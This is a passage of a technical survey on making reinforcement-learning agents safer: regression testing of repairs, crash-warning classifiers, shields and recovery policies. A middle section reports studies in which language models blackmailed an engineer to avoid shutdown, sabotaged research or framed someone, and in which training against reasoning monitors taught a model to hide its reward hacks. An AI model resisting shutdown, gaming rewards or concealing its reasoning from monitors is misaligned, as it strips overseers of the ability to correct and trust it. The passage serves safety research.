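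Before accepting a repair, engineers can also run regression tests. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents through explicit rules, adds every failed case to a test suite that grows with each round:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup F_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the suite before round $t$ and $F_t$ is the set of new failures. This stops old failures from returning unnoticed. But a suite built only from failures would have missed every regression fault in BipedalWalker, because the original policy had passed those cases. The suite therefore also needs a large sample of cases that the policy handles well.

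*Kintsugi* (2026), which expresses robot policies as editable rules, accepts an edit only if it improves the target cases without making protected older cases worse. In a task where a robot fits nuts onto pegs, some edits succeeded five times out of five in the situations they targeted, while an older regression test stayed at four out of five. Such small tests can easily overstate a policy's reliability, since one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will pass all five trials about a third of the time. With large tests, a strict ban on new failures can reject useful repairs. It would have rejected all six BipedalWalker repairs, including the one that helped against every tester.

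*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) has an AI agent write programs that rescue a robot from failures, then uses the successful runs for training. The agent first tries each program on a few failures and, if it works, on more starting states from the same group. Testing on these neighbouring cases can reveal a narrow kind of overfitting, where a program works only from one starting state, but a regression test is still needed to check whether the repair makes behaviour worse elsewhere.

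Repairs can also leave the policy's weights unchanged. *Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to use a language-model agent's failures to patch the software around it. Across 21 agents and three benchmarks, success rates rose in 56 of 63 combinations, stayed the same in four and fell by at most two percentage points in three. These results are better than BipedalWalker's, but a benchmark average can rise even if some tasks that used to succeed begin to fail. Each agent also received new patches, so the results show that the method of writing patches carries over to other agents, but they don't show that any individual patch does.

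These checks do not replace a search with a different tester after the repair. The BipedalWalker results also suggest including random testing every time, because it takes little compute and its crash rate is easy to interpret.

### Using the crashes as warnings

Crash data can also train a monitor, which cannot cause regression faults because it leaves the policy unchanged. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize an approaching crash from 25 consecutive steps of observations and actions. They used the last 25 steps of episodes that crashed and 25 steps chosen at random from successful episodes. Each dataset had 3,000 samples, 30 per cent of them from crashes.

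The classifiers carried over to other testers much better than the repairs. They were 93 to 100 per cent accurate on crashes from every tester. They usually raised false alarms on less than 1 per cent of normal samples, and never on more than 5.2 per cent.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because 70 per cent of the samples were normal and a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right about all of those. The classifier trained on random testing's crashes was 93.2 per cent accurate on the test set with CureFuzz's crashes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.24 per cent. If crashes again made up 30 per cent of that test set, the classifier missed about 22 per cent of them.

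Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long walk. A successful walk of 300 steps contains 12 separate windows of 25 steps, so at 0.24 per cent per window, nearly 3 per cent of successful walks would trigger an alarm. In 1,000 ordinary walks, there would be about 28 false alarms, compared with 16 real crashes.

A bigger problem is that the robot may already be falling in the last 25 steps before a crash, and falls may look much alike however they began. This could explain why the warnings carry over so well but the repairs do not, since a repair has to correct the earlier mistake. To find out whether the monitor is useful, researchers would need to measure how long before the crash it raises the alarm and whether any policy could still prevent the fall then.

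### Training language models on cases like the test

Developers of language models face the same question when a test exposes bad behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic placed AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their main test used three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

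The first repair was to train the model on about 10,000 generated transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the generated responses also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on about 85 million tokens of such data (a token is a word or part of one) reduced it to about 1 per cent.

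The repair was almost complete on the original test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two Claude models differ in other ways, so the audits of the experimental models are better evidence.

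The data that worked best resembled the test much less. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audit.

This result depended on the quality of the demonstrated answers as well as the range of situations. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than before training. Two other broad approaches also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate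 of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training made behaviour on the test improve somewhat faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their scores on the three scenarios, so those scores are not a held-out test of the winning dataset. They also warn that scoring zero on their current tests does not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran a new search for such failures in models from six developers, including its own.

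### When training hides the failure

A repair can also make failures harder to see. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes one run in which training acted directly on this reasoning.

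The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If these features fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On this scale, unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would then have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

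Training on the reasoning probably made the model mention its hacks less, since hacking-related words stayed about as common in a comparable run once the reasoning was no longer visible. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had similarly reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

*predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* separates the reward for the final output from the reward for the reasoning text. If a shortcut earns the first reward and mentioning it in the reasoning loses the second, the model scores best by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A repair has to change the reward for the shortcut itself. Google avoids training directly against its monitors so that the reasoning stays informative, according to a passage from its report that the blogger thezvi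 quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### Where the comparison with regions breaks down

In both the walker and the language models, training can improve the score on a familiar test without making the system safer elsewhere. But the idea of an unsafe region fits language models only loosely. A walker's starting conditions are 15 numbers, so an engineer can change them slightly and measure how far apart two failures are. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure the distance between situations for a language model. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so a trivial change of wording can matter a great deal. Training on examples of advice to a user, which look quite different from the test, can also work better than training on near copies of the test.

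The effect of a repair also depends on what the model learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents. Earlier training affects a walker too, but its engineers can check the result over a known range of starting states. A language model has no such range to sample evenly, so the 22 per cent rate of misbehaviour, measured in three invented scenarios, is weak evidence of the risk in ordinary use.

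The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable failures also mostly disappears for language models. A robot may reach a position from which no action prevents a fall, but a language model can always decline to blackmail someone. Every such failure is therefore repairable in principle, and engineers don't need to set any aside.

Unlike a walker, a language model can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier models and that it is unclear how much this affects its behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a large held-out test will underestimate how often it fails in use.

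## Building shields from unsafe regions

Engineers can leave the policy unchanged and put a shield around it. The shield needs a rule for which actions are too dangerous in each state the agent might reach.

### Before or after the policy chooses

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose any action, then replaces it if it is too risky. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the allowed action that the policy rates highest.

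Pre-shields work only with training algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shields work with any algorithm, but they can distort learning. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead. If the algorithm credits the resulting reward to accelerating, the agent learns something false about accelerating. The algorithm should credit the action the shield carried out.

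Most shields use a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action. This is the probability of a failure within the next $h$ steps if the agent takes the action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$risk(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1 - p^*_{h-1}(s')\big)$$

Here $p^*_{h-1}(s')$ is the highest probability of staying safe for the remaining $h-1$ steps. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most ε. If no action qualifies, the version by Pranger and Könighofer allows only the least risky actions. The formula does not contain π, so this shield stays valid when engineers retrain the policy.

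The limit applies to single decisions, and the risk over a whole episode can be much higher. The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues illustrates this with two actions. Action A is always safe, while B causes a failure 10 per cent of the time. The probability of failure over four steps must be at most 10 per cent. At each step, the shield calculates the risk of B as 10 per cent because it assumes that the agent will choose A from then on, so it allows B. A policy that takes B all four times therefore fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because shields that count past risks tend to be harder to compute and more restrictive.

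Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative limit instead. Their shield allows an action if

$$\rho \cdot risk(s,a) \;\leq\; \min_{a'} risk(s,a')$$

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves at least one action, but it can be lenient in the wrong places. If two actions have risks of 30 and 40 per cent, it allows both. If the risks are 0 and 1 per cent, it blocks the second, however small ρ is, as long as it is above zero. Engineers can set ρ to 1 in critical states, which leaves only the safest actions.

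Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that checked for danger up to ten steps ahead in the game Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1 to 7 per cent, because ten steps was too short a horizon for detecting that the ghosts were closing in from all sides.

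They also shielded a forklift robot in a simulated warehouse, but only at the crossings nearest the busy exit. Shielding two crossings raised the success rate from 16 to 31 per cent, and shielding eight raised it to 71 per cent. Shielding more than eight made little further difference. An agent may therefore need a shield in only a small part of the environment, and a map of the unsafe region can show which part.

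### Running the shield only where the policy fails

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use verification to decide where the shield should run. They trained more than 250 agents for each of two tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves among obstacles in two dimensions, and in Mapless Navigation, a robot crosses an unknown area using only local sensors. The five best Particle World agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier still found inputs for which each would choose a dangerous action.

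A shield that ran at every step prevented all collisions in Particle World, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computing time. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, so most of that computation was wasted. Corsi and colleagues reduced the waste in five steps:

1. Split the input space into boxes. A tool called ε-ProVe samples inputs from each box and keeps splitting it until the samples contain no unsafe decisions or the tool gives up and marks the whole box as unsafe.
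2. Check the apparently safe boxes formally. Sampling can miss a rare error, so the verifier Marabou either proves that the policy behaves correctly throughout a box or finds a counterexample. Boxes with counterexamples join the unsafe set.
3. Cluster the unsafe boxes. There were about 60,000 in Particle World, and searching such a long list at every step would be slow. Merging neighbouring boxes shortens the list. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which causes unnecessary calls to the shield but no danger.
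4. Compress the result into a short logical formula.
5. While the agent runs, check whether the current input lies in the unsafe set, and call the shield only if it does.

Preparation took about two hours per Particle World agent on a computing cluster, nearly all of it for the formal check. The table gives the range over five agents for each task. A time of 1 is the time taken to run the policy without a shield.

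| Task | Time with shield always on | Time with guided shield | Steps with guided shield on | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 | 13–22 | 29–45% | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 | 1.5–3.6 | 1–62% | 21–71% |

The savings are substantial, but in Particle World at least two thirds of the remaining calls were probably unnecessary, since the full shield had changed so few actions. One unsafe input is enough to mark a whole box as unsafe, and clustering adds more safe inputs. The absolute times depend on the 1,000 logical formulas that Corsi and colleagues put in each shield, so a simpler shield would slow the agent less.

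The guarantee is also weaker in Mapless Navigation, where Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check to save time, so the safe boxes there are only probably safe. They also left step 4 out of the timed runs because the formula was slightly slower to use than the list of boxes. Even with the formal check, someone has to express safety as a rule about the network's inputs and outputs, which requires knowing how the robot moves.

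Unlike a full shield, the guided shield switches off wherever the verifier found the policy's choices safe. That result applies only to the policy that was checked, so if engineers retrain the policy, they have to repeat the splitting and the formal check before they can safely leave the shield off anywhere.

### Recording mistakes

The shields described so far need a hand-written model. The simplest way to build a shield from experience is to keep a table of catastrophic actions. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, add such a table to the training algorithm PPO and call the result ShieldPPO. Whenever the agent takes a catastrophic action, the algorithm stores the state and the action, and the shield blocks that action in that state from then on.

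ShieldPPO was tested in a gridworld where lava appeared at random. The agent could not see the lava, but it received a code for the current arrangement, so it could recognize one it had met before. The reward was 10 points for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only method that reliably learned the best route. Ordinary PPO usually learned to stand still, probably because it had been penalized repeatedly for the same mistakes. One safe-learning method made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, but only because its agent hardly moved.

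Agents can easily share a table, and ten agents that did so learned the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. Before deployment, testers could also fill the table with the faults they had found, since Schmalz and Jain define a fault as a state and an action, the same form as a table entry.

However, the method covers only mistakes that have already been made. In a continuous environment the agent practically never returns to exactly the same state, so a table that requires exact matches would block almost nothing. A neural network trained on the table could recognize similar states, but it might also allow a recorded mistake or block a safe action.

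The experiments also assumed that the agent learns at once which action was the mistake. In practice, a crash may be unavoidable before the last action, as with the car speeding towards the kerb. The table then has to contain the earlier decision to drive so fast, and finding that decision requires a simulator or an accident investigation. When outcomes are partly random, a table that recorded every action followed by a crash would also permanently block some good actions after one unlucky outcome.

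### Re-estimating the model during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers know which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. While the agent trains, their program counts the transitions it observes. Every 1,000 episodes, it turns the counts into a range for each probability and calculates a new shield.

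The standard version is cautious and uses the worst values in the ranges. If the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one would allow it. In the experiments, the limit was a 5 per cent risk over the next 100 steps. When no action met this limit, the shield allowed actions whose risk was within one percentage point of the safest action's.

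A cautious shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that the agent has hardly tried. Once the shield blocks an action, the agent collects no new data about it, so the action may stay blocked forever. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action in 5 per cent of steps, even if the shield would block it. This helped the agent find better routes in two of the five test environments, but it means that the shield does not fully protect the agent during training.

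They repeated each experiment 100 times. In Gravity, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy failed in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield and in about 4 per cent with the adaptive shield. In Crossroads, where the more rewarding of two roads is dangerous, the adaptive shield reduced the failure rate from 40.1 per cent to zero.

The shield did worse in a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane. The agent found a mediocre route early and kept using it. The estimates for this route became precise, which made it look safer than routes with little data, and the shield then kept the agent on it. The final policy failed more often when the shield was updated more frequently, in 12.9 per cent of episodes with a new shield every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent with a new one every 2,000. The early shields probably rested on too little data and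 fixed the agent's behaviour too soon.

More data corrects wrong probabilities but not a wrong list of possible transitions. If nobody has listed skidding as a possibility for a car, the program gives it zero probability, and the shield will allow actions that lead to skidding.

### Guarding against a range of models

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect the data before training. A simulator supplies between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, and a standard statistical method turns them into ranges that should all contain the true transition probabilities with 95 per cent confidence.

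If an action causes no failures in 100 samples, a shield based on the observed frequency would set its risk to zero. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure probability extends to 3.6 per cent. If a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and all their intervals must be correct at once with 95 per cent confidence, each interval must be wider, and this one extends to about 10 per cent. The robust shield is computed for the worst combination of probabilities within these intervals.

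It also solves the problem of risks that add up over an episode. The shield starts with a budget, which is the failure probability the engineers will tolerate, and carries it from step to step. An action is allowed only if the expected budget after it, in the worst case, is no larger than the budget before it. A failure counts as a budget of 1. In the example with actions A and B, the starting budget is 0.1. If the agent takes B, the budget $b$ that remains after a safe outcome must satisfy

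$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times b \;\leq\; 0.1$$

so $b$ has to be zero. The agent can take B once and must then choose A for the rest of the episode, which keeps the total risk at 10 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the requirement for every model in the range. They also prove, under some conditions, that the shield rules out hardly any reward that a safe policy could earn.

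They tested it on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs, and Pac-Man. Shields based on observed frequencies earned good rewards but often missed the required safety level when samples were few. The robust shields met that level. They earned less at first, but came close to the performance of a shield with the true model as the samples increased. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

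The proof is stronger evidence of safety than these tests, which used only 15 episodes per measurement in each of three runs. A policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes would have a 46 per cent chance of passing all 15.

The 95 per cent confidence covers only sampling error. If the simulator differs from reality, more samples only give more precise estimates of the wrong probabilities. A transition can also be possible but too rare to appear in the samples, so the engineers must either know all the possible transitions or assume a minimum probability for each. A shield of this kind also cannot correct for a camera that fails to recognize an obstacle, because the shield then looks up the risk for the wrong state.

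### What happens when the shield comes off

The main objection to shielding during training is that the policy may come to depend on the shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) provide the evidence in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. The shield blocked turns that were too likely to end in a collision.

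They trained agents in four ways and let each final policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. This table gives the results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks and cut off their opponent.

| Training | Games won, shield off | Games won, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| The same, with penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
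| Shield with a 50% risk limit and penalties | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. When tested without the shield, they won fewer games and collided more often than the agent trained without it. More cautious agents, trained mainly to collect apples, showed the same pattern. Könighofer and colleagues seem to have trained one agent for each setting, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the agent trained without a shield did better in both cases when tested without one.

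This is probably because a shielded agent never experiences the consequences of a dangerous action. For example, a corridor might contain an apple worth 10 points, but one time in five the other snake cuts the agent off and the agent loses 100 points. Entering is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12 points. An unshielded agent learns this by crashing. A shielded agent never enters, so its network estimates the value from other corridors with apples. That estimate may be close to +10, in which case the agent goes for the apple once the shield is removed.

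An "informed" shield subtracts 100 points for each action it blocks, so the agent learns about the danger without taking the action. With the 1 per cent limit, the penalty raised the number of games won without a shield from 698 to 776, still well short of 870. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to learn from because a blocked action might not cause a crash until several steps later. The agent may also lack practice. The shield keeps it out of close calls, so it has little chance to learn how to escape from them, much as π₁ in the gridworld seldom trained in some parts of the grid. With the 50 per cent limit, the agent learned even less about moderate risks, because the shield penalized only the most dangerous turns.

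With the shield on, all four policies won between 906 and 925 games, and differences this small could be due to chance. In this experiment, then, training under the shield gave no clear advantage over adding it afterwards. An agent trained under a shield also still needs the shield after training. The benefit of training under the shield was that the agent crashed less while learning, which matters for a real robot but hardly matters in a simulator. Engineers who can train in simulation could train without a shield and add one later, as Corsi and colleagues did.

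This order is especially sensible if the shield might sometimes be unavailable. The Snake shield computes while the snake travels to the next crossing. In the slowest case, looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second and looking 20 steps ahead took about three seconds, and the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for an answer. A car on a motorway cannot wait, so if the shield misses its deadline, the car has only its policy to rely on.

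### Blocking too much and too little

Sometimes a shield removes a danger with almost no loss of return. In the earlier gridworld example, the route with a 1/9 chance of ending in lava earned only slightly more than the safe one, so a shield that limits this chance to 5 per cent would hardly lower the return.

Usually the cost is higher. Brorholt and colleagues varied how far ahead the shield looked in Gravity, with the same 5 per cent limit throughout:

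| Steps ahead | Average reward | Episodes with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Looking 25 steps ahead instead of 6 prevents about 26 failures per 100 episodes and lowers reward by 2.45 points per episode, or roughly 10 points for each failure prevented. Going from 100 steps to 200 prevents only 2.5 failures per 100 episodes and lowers reward by 7.03 points per episode, or about 280 points for each failure prevented. If the reward leaves out the penalty for failing, as it does in the paper's training curves, the 200-step horizon is worthwhile only where preventing a failure is worth more than about 280 points.

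Much of the lost reward comes from not knowing the environment. With the true probabilities and a horizon of 100 steps, the shielded agent earned 19.86 points and failed in 4.5 per cent of episodes. With the adaptive shield, the agent failed at almost the same rate but earned less than half as much. Better data can therefore recover reward with less added risk than a looser limit.

A shield that blocks too much can also slow learning. The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues describes a simulated delivery drone flying past buildings in the wind. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than it would have flown otherwise. It learned faster and collected more reward than with no shield. A shield that allowed no risk made it take a longer route and lowered its reward.

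Jansen and colleagues propose loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress and tightening it again once progress resumes. This requires no new calculation, because the risk of every action is already stored. Loosening the shield seems unwise, though, when the agent is stuck because every way forward is dangerous, since that is where the shield is most needed.

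## Recovery policies that take over near danger

A shield can stop an agent from making things worse, but the agent may then be stuck where every way forward is dangerous. To lead it out, engineers can train a recovery policy alongside the task policy. The task policy is trained to earn reward, and the recovery policy is trained only to return the system to safety. Before each action, a safety critic estimates the risk, and if the estimate is too high, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy. A crash-warning classifier, by contrast, only raises an alarm. Repair methods use a critic to constrain retraining, but here the critic determines which policy acts.

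### Recovery RL

Earlier methods of this kind needed a model of the environment's dynamics or a hand-designed safety controller. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learned both the critic and the recovery policy from data:

1. Collect examples of violations. In the navigation tasks, a simple program placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The examples don't need to show the task itself.
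2. Train the critic and the recovery policy on these examples.
3. Let the task policy propose an action. If the critic's estimate for it exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{risk}$, the recovery policy acts instead. The states and actions above the threshold form the recovery zone.
4. After each step, update the task policy on the reward, and the critic and recovery policy on safety.

The critic learns by moving its estimate towards this target:

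$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{risk}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi}\big[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ violates the safety property and 0 otherwise, and π is the combined behaviour of the two policies. The estimate is therefore 1 at a violation and is multiplied by $\gamma_{risk}$ for each step before it.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. This score is sensitive when violations are few, since 100 successes score 50.5 with one violation and 20.2 with four. But in Object Extraction, where a robot has to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, Recovery RL also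 had the most successes and the fewest violations, provided that the recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics. A simpler recovery network, trained only to lower the critic's estimate, did much worse.

The experiments also used a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. The robot had to use camera images to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method, with three runs for each.

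Most of the benefit came from the violations collected in advance. Without them, performance in Object Extraction fell sharply, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after step 2 did much less harm. The method still worked with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained only about 18.

### What the handover threshold means

Because risk is discounted, the threshold accounts for how soon a failure would come as well as how likely it is. In the Maze task, $\gamma_{risk}$ was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15. If a collision is certain two actions from now, the risk is 0.5², or 0.25, so the recovery policy takes over. If it is certain three actions from now, the risk is 0.125, and the task policy keeps control. A one-in-four chance of a collision on the next action also gives 0.125, so the rule treats these last two situations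 alike. On the da Vinci robot, $\gamma_{risk}$ was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05, so the recovery policy takes over when a certain collision is five or fewer actions away.

Engineers can make the recovery policy take over earlier by lowering the threshold or raising $\gamma_{risk}$. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if $\gamma_{risk}$ is too high, the estimated risk spreads through so much of the environment that the critic can hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

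*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the critic with a learned model that simulates the next few steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted violations. The paper compared this model with Recovery RL's critic in four simulated tasks. In a football task, where a robot must not let the ball roll out of bounds, 1,687 episodes had a failure with the critic, 92 per cent more than the 879 with the model. In the other three tasks, the critic led to 14 to 32 per cent more, though in one of them the results varied too much between runs to show a clear advantage for the model.

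### RECREG and the probabilistic safe set

A critic can also predict what would happen if the recovery policy took over after the next action. Suppose a car is 50 metres from a kerb and needs 20 metres to stop. A critic that predicts what happens if the task policy keeps driving can raise the alarm at 50 metres, while one that predicts what happens if the recovery policy brakes raises it just before the car has 20 metres left. The later alarm gives the task policy more freedom but leaves no margin if the brakes are weaker than expected.

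Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use the second rule. Their recovery policy, which they call the backup policy, learns to minimize the probability of ever violating the safety property, however far in the future. The task policy may take action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-p_{\pi_b}(s')\big) \;<\; \varepsilon_t$$

where $\pi_b$ is the backup policy and $\varepsilon_t$ the risk allowed at that step. The states that meet this condition form the probabilistic safe set for the action. The formula resembles a shield's, with a trained backup in place of the best possible policy. As the backup improves, the set grows towards the largest one possible. RECREG can calculate the risk from a known model, estimate the model from observed transitions, or learn the risk directly with a critic.

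The method also covers rules about the order and timing of events, called regular safety properties. In the Atari game Seaquest, one rule requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The same position may be fine five steps after the pickup but a violation after 31, so the state must include the time since the pickup. RECREG adds a finite automaton that tracks which stage of the rule the agent has reached. This increases the number of states, so a grid of 225 cells with a 22-stage rule has 4,950.

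To limit the risk over a whole episode, the allowances $\varepsilon_t$ must add up to no more than the total risk the engineers accept. If that total is 5 per cent over 400 steps, equal shares are 0.0125 per cent each. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk then stays within 5 per cent, as long as the backup policy alone would meet that limit from every starting state. This seems too optimistic, because if the starting state carries a 4 per cent risk even under the backup policy, the task policy's allowances can bring the total close to 9 per cent. Engineers can avoid this by subtracting the starting risk from the total they accept before setting the allowances.

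In experiments on Bridge Crossing, a slippery grid with lava, RECREG with a learned critic was safe in 99.8 per cent of episodes and almost always reached the goal. Three standard methods that limit the average safety cost earned no reward there. In another grid, however, these methods met the 95 per cent safety requirement and earned the full reward of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for RECREG.

RECREG's performance depended heavily on its risk estimates in a small version of Pac-Man with a 99 per cent safety requirement. With the true transition probabilities, it was safe in 99.7 per cent of episodes and earned a reward of 0.995 out of a possible 1. With a learned critic, it was safe in only 89.4 per cent. With an estimated model, it was safe in 98.4 per cent, but its reward fell to 0.06.

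In Seaquest, the violation rate was 0.179 per cent with no safety method and 0.025 per cent with the 30-step rule, which did not lower the score. An earlier method by the same researchers did about as well.

Goodall and Belardinelli describe Recovery RL as overly cautious, but they show its results only in charts. In most tasks they set its threshold by dividing the risk budget equally, a rule they call typically too conservative. In Bridge Crossing this gave a threshold of 0.000125, while Thananjeyan and colleagues had used 0.05 to 0.35. This setting may therefore explain some of the caution.

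### Which action should the task policy learn from?

When the recovery policy replaces an action, the reward and next state come from an action that the task policy did not choose. Suppose a robot loses one point per step and can reach its goal in six steps by going around a hole. Its network wrongly estimates that going straight ahead would take three steps. Each time the network proposes "ahead", the recovery policy moves the robot back one cell.

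Recovery RL credits the outcome to the proposed action. The robot learns that proposing "ahead" leads to one step back, one step to return and six to go around, for a value of −8. Taking the detour immediately has a value of −6, so the robot learns to do that. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded in Object Extraction.

In this way, the task policy learns to treat the recovery policy as part of the environment. If recovery carried the robot around the hole in five steps, proposing the dangerous action would be the best choice. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues had already pointed out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that a shield has to stay on after training if the agent credits unsafe actions with the rewards of their safe replacements. Goodall and Belardinelli add that if the critic fails to block some dangerous actions early in training, the task policy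 may learn that they earn high rewards and keep proposing them.

The opposite choice is to learn from the executed action, which *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) calls "corrected action". Li and colleagues do this, as do Shithil and Liu (2026) in *SEVI*, where a robot arm inserts a USB connector. What the robot learns about moving back is then true, but it learns nothing about "ahead", so the estimate of −3 may not change and the robot may propose the same action again.

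Li and colleagues argue that learning from corrections improves the task policy, assuming that safe actions are better on average than risky ones and that the recovery policy usually picks safe ones. Their proof compares the average quality of the executed actions with that of the actions the task policy would have chosen. This shows that the two policies together do better than the task policy alone, but not that the task policy learns more from the corrected actions.

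Learning from executed actions failed in Recovery RL but worked on these robots, perhaps because both task policies learned a safe route early on from demonstrations of the whole task. But Recovery RL's agent also had some demonstrations in Object Extraction, and neither of the newer papers tests the two labels side by side, so the reason remains unclear.

RECREG learns from both actions, updating the executed one as usual and assigning the rejected one a value of zero. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the robot learns that "ahead" is worthless and goes around the hole. The proof requires non-negative rewards. With a penalty for every step, zero would be higher than the value of any permitted route, and the robot would prefer the rejected action. Media Streaming, one of the paper's test tasks, has only zero and negative rewards, so engineers would have to shift them upwards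 or replace zero with a sufficiently low value.

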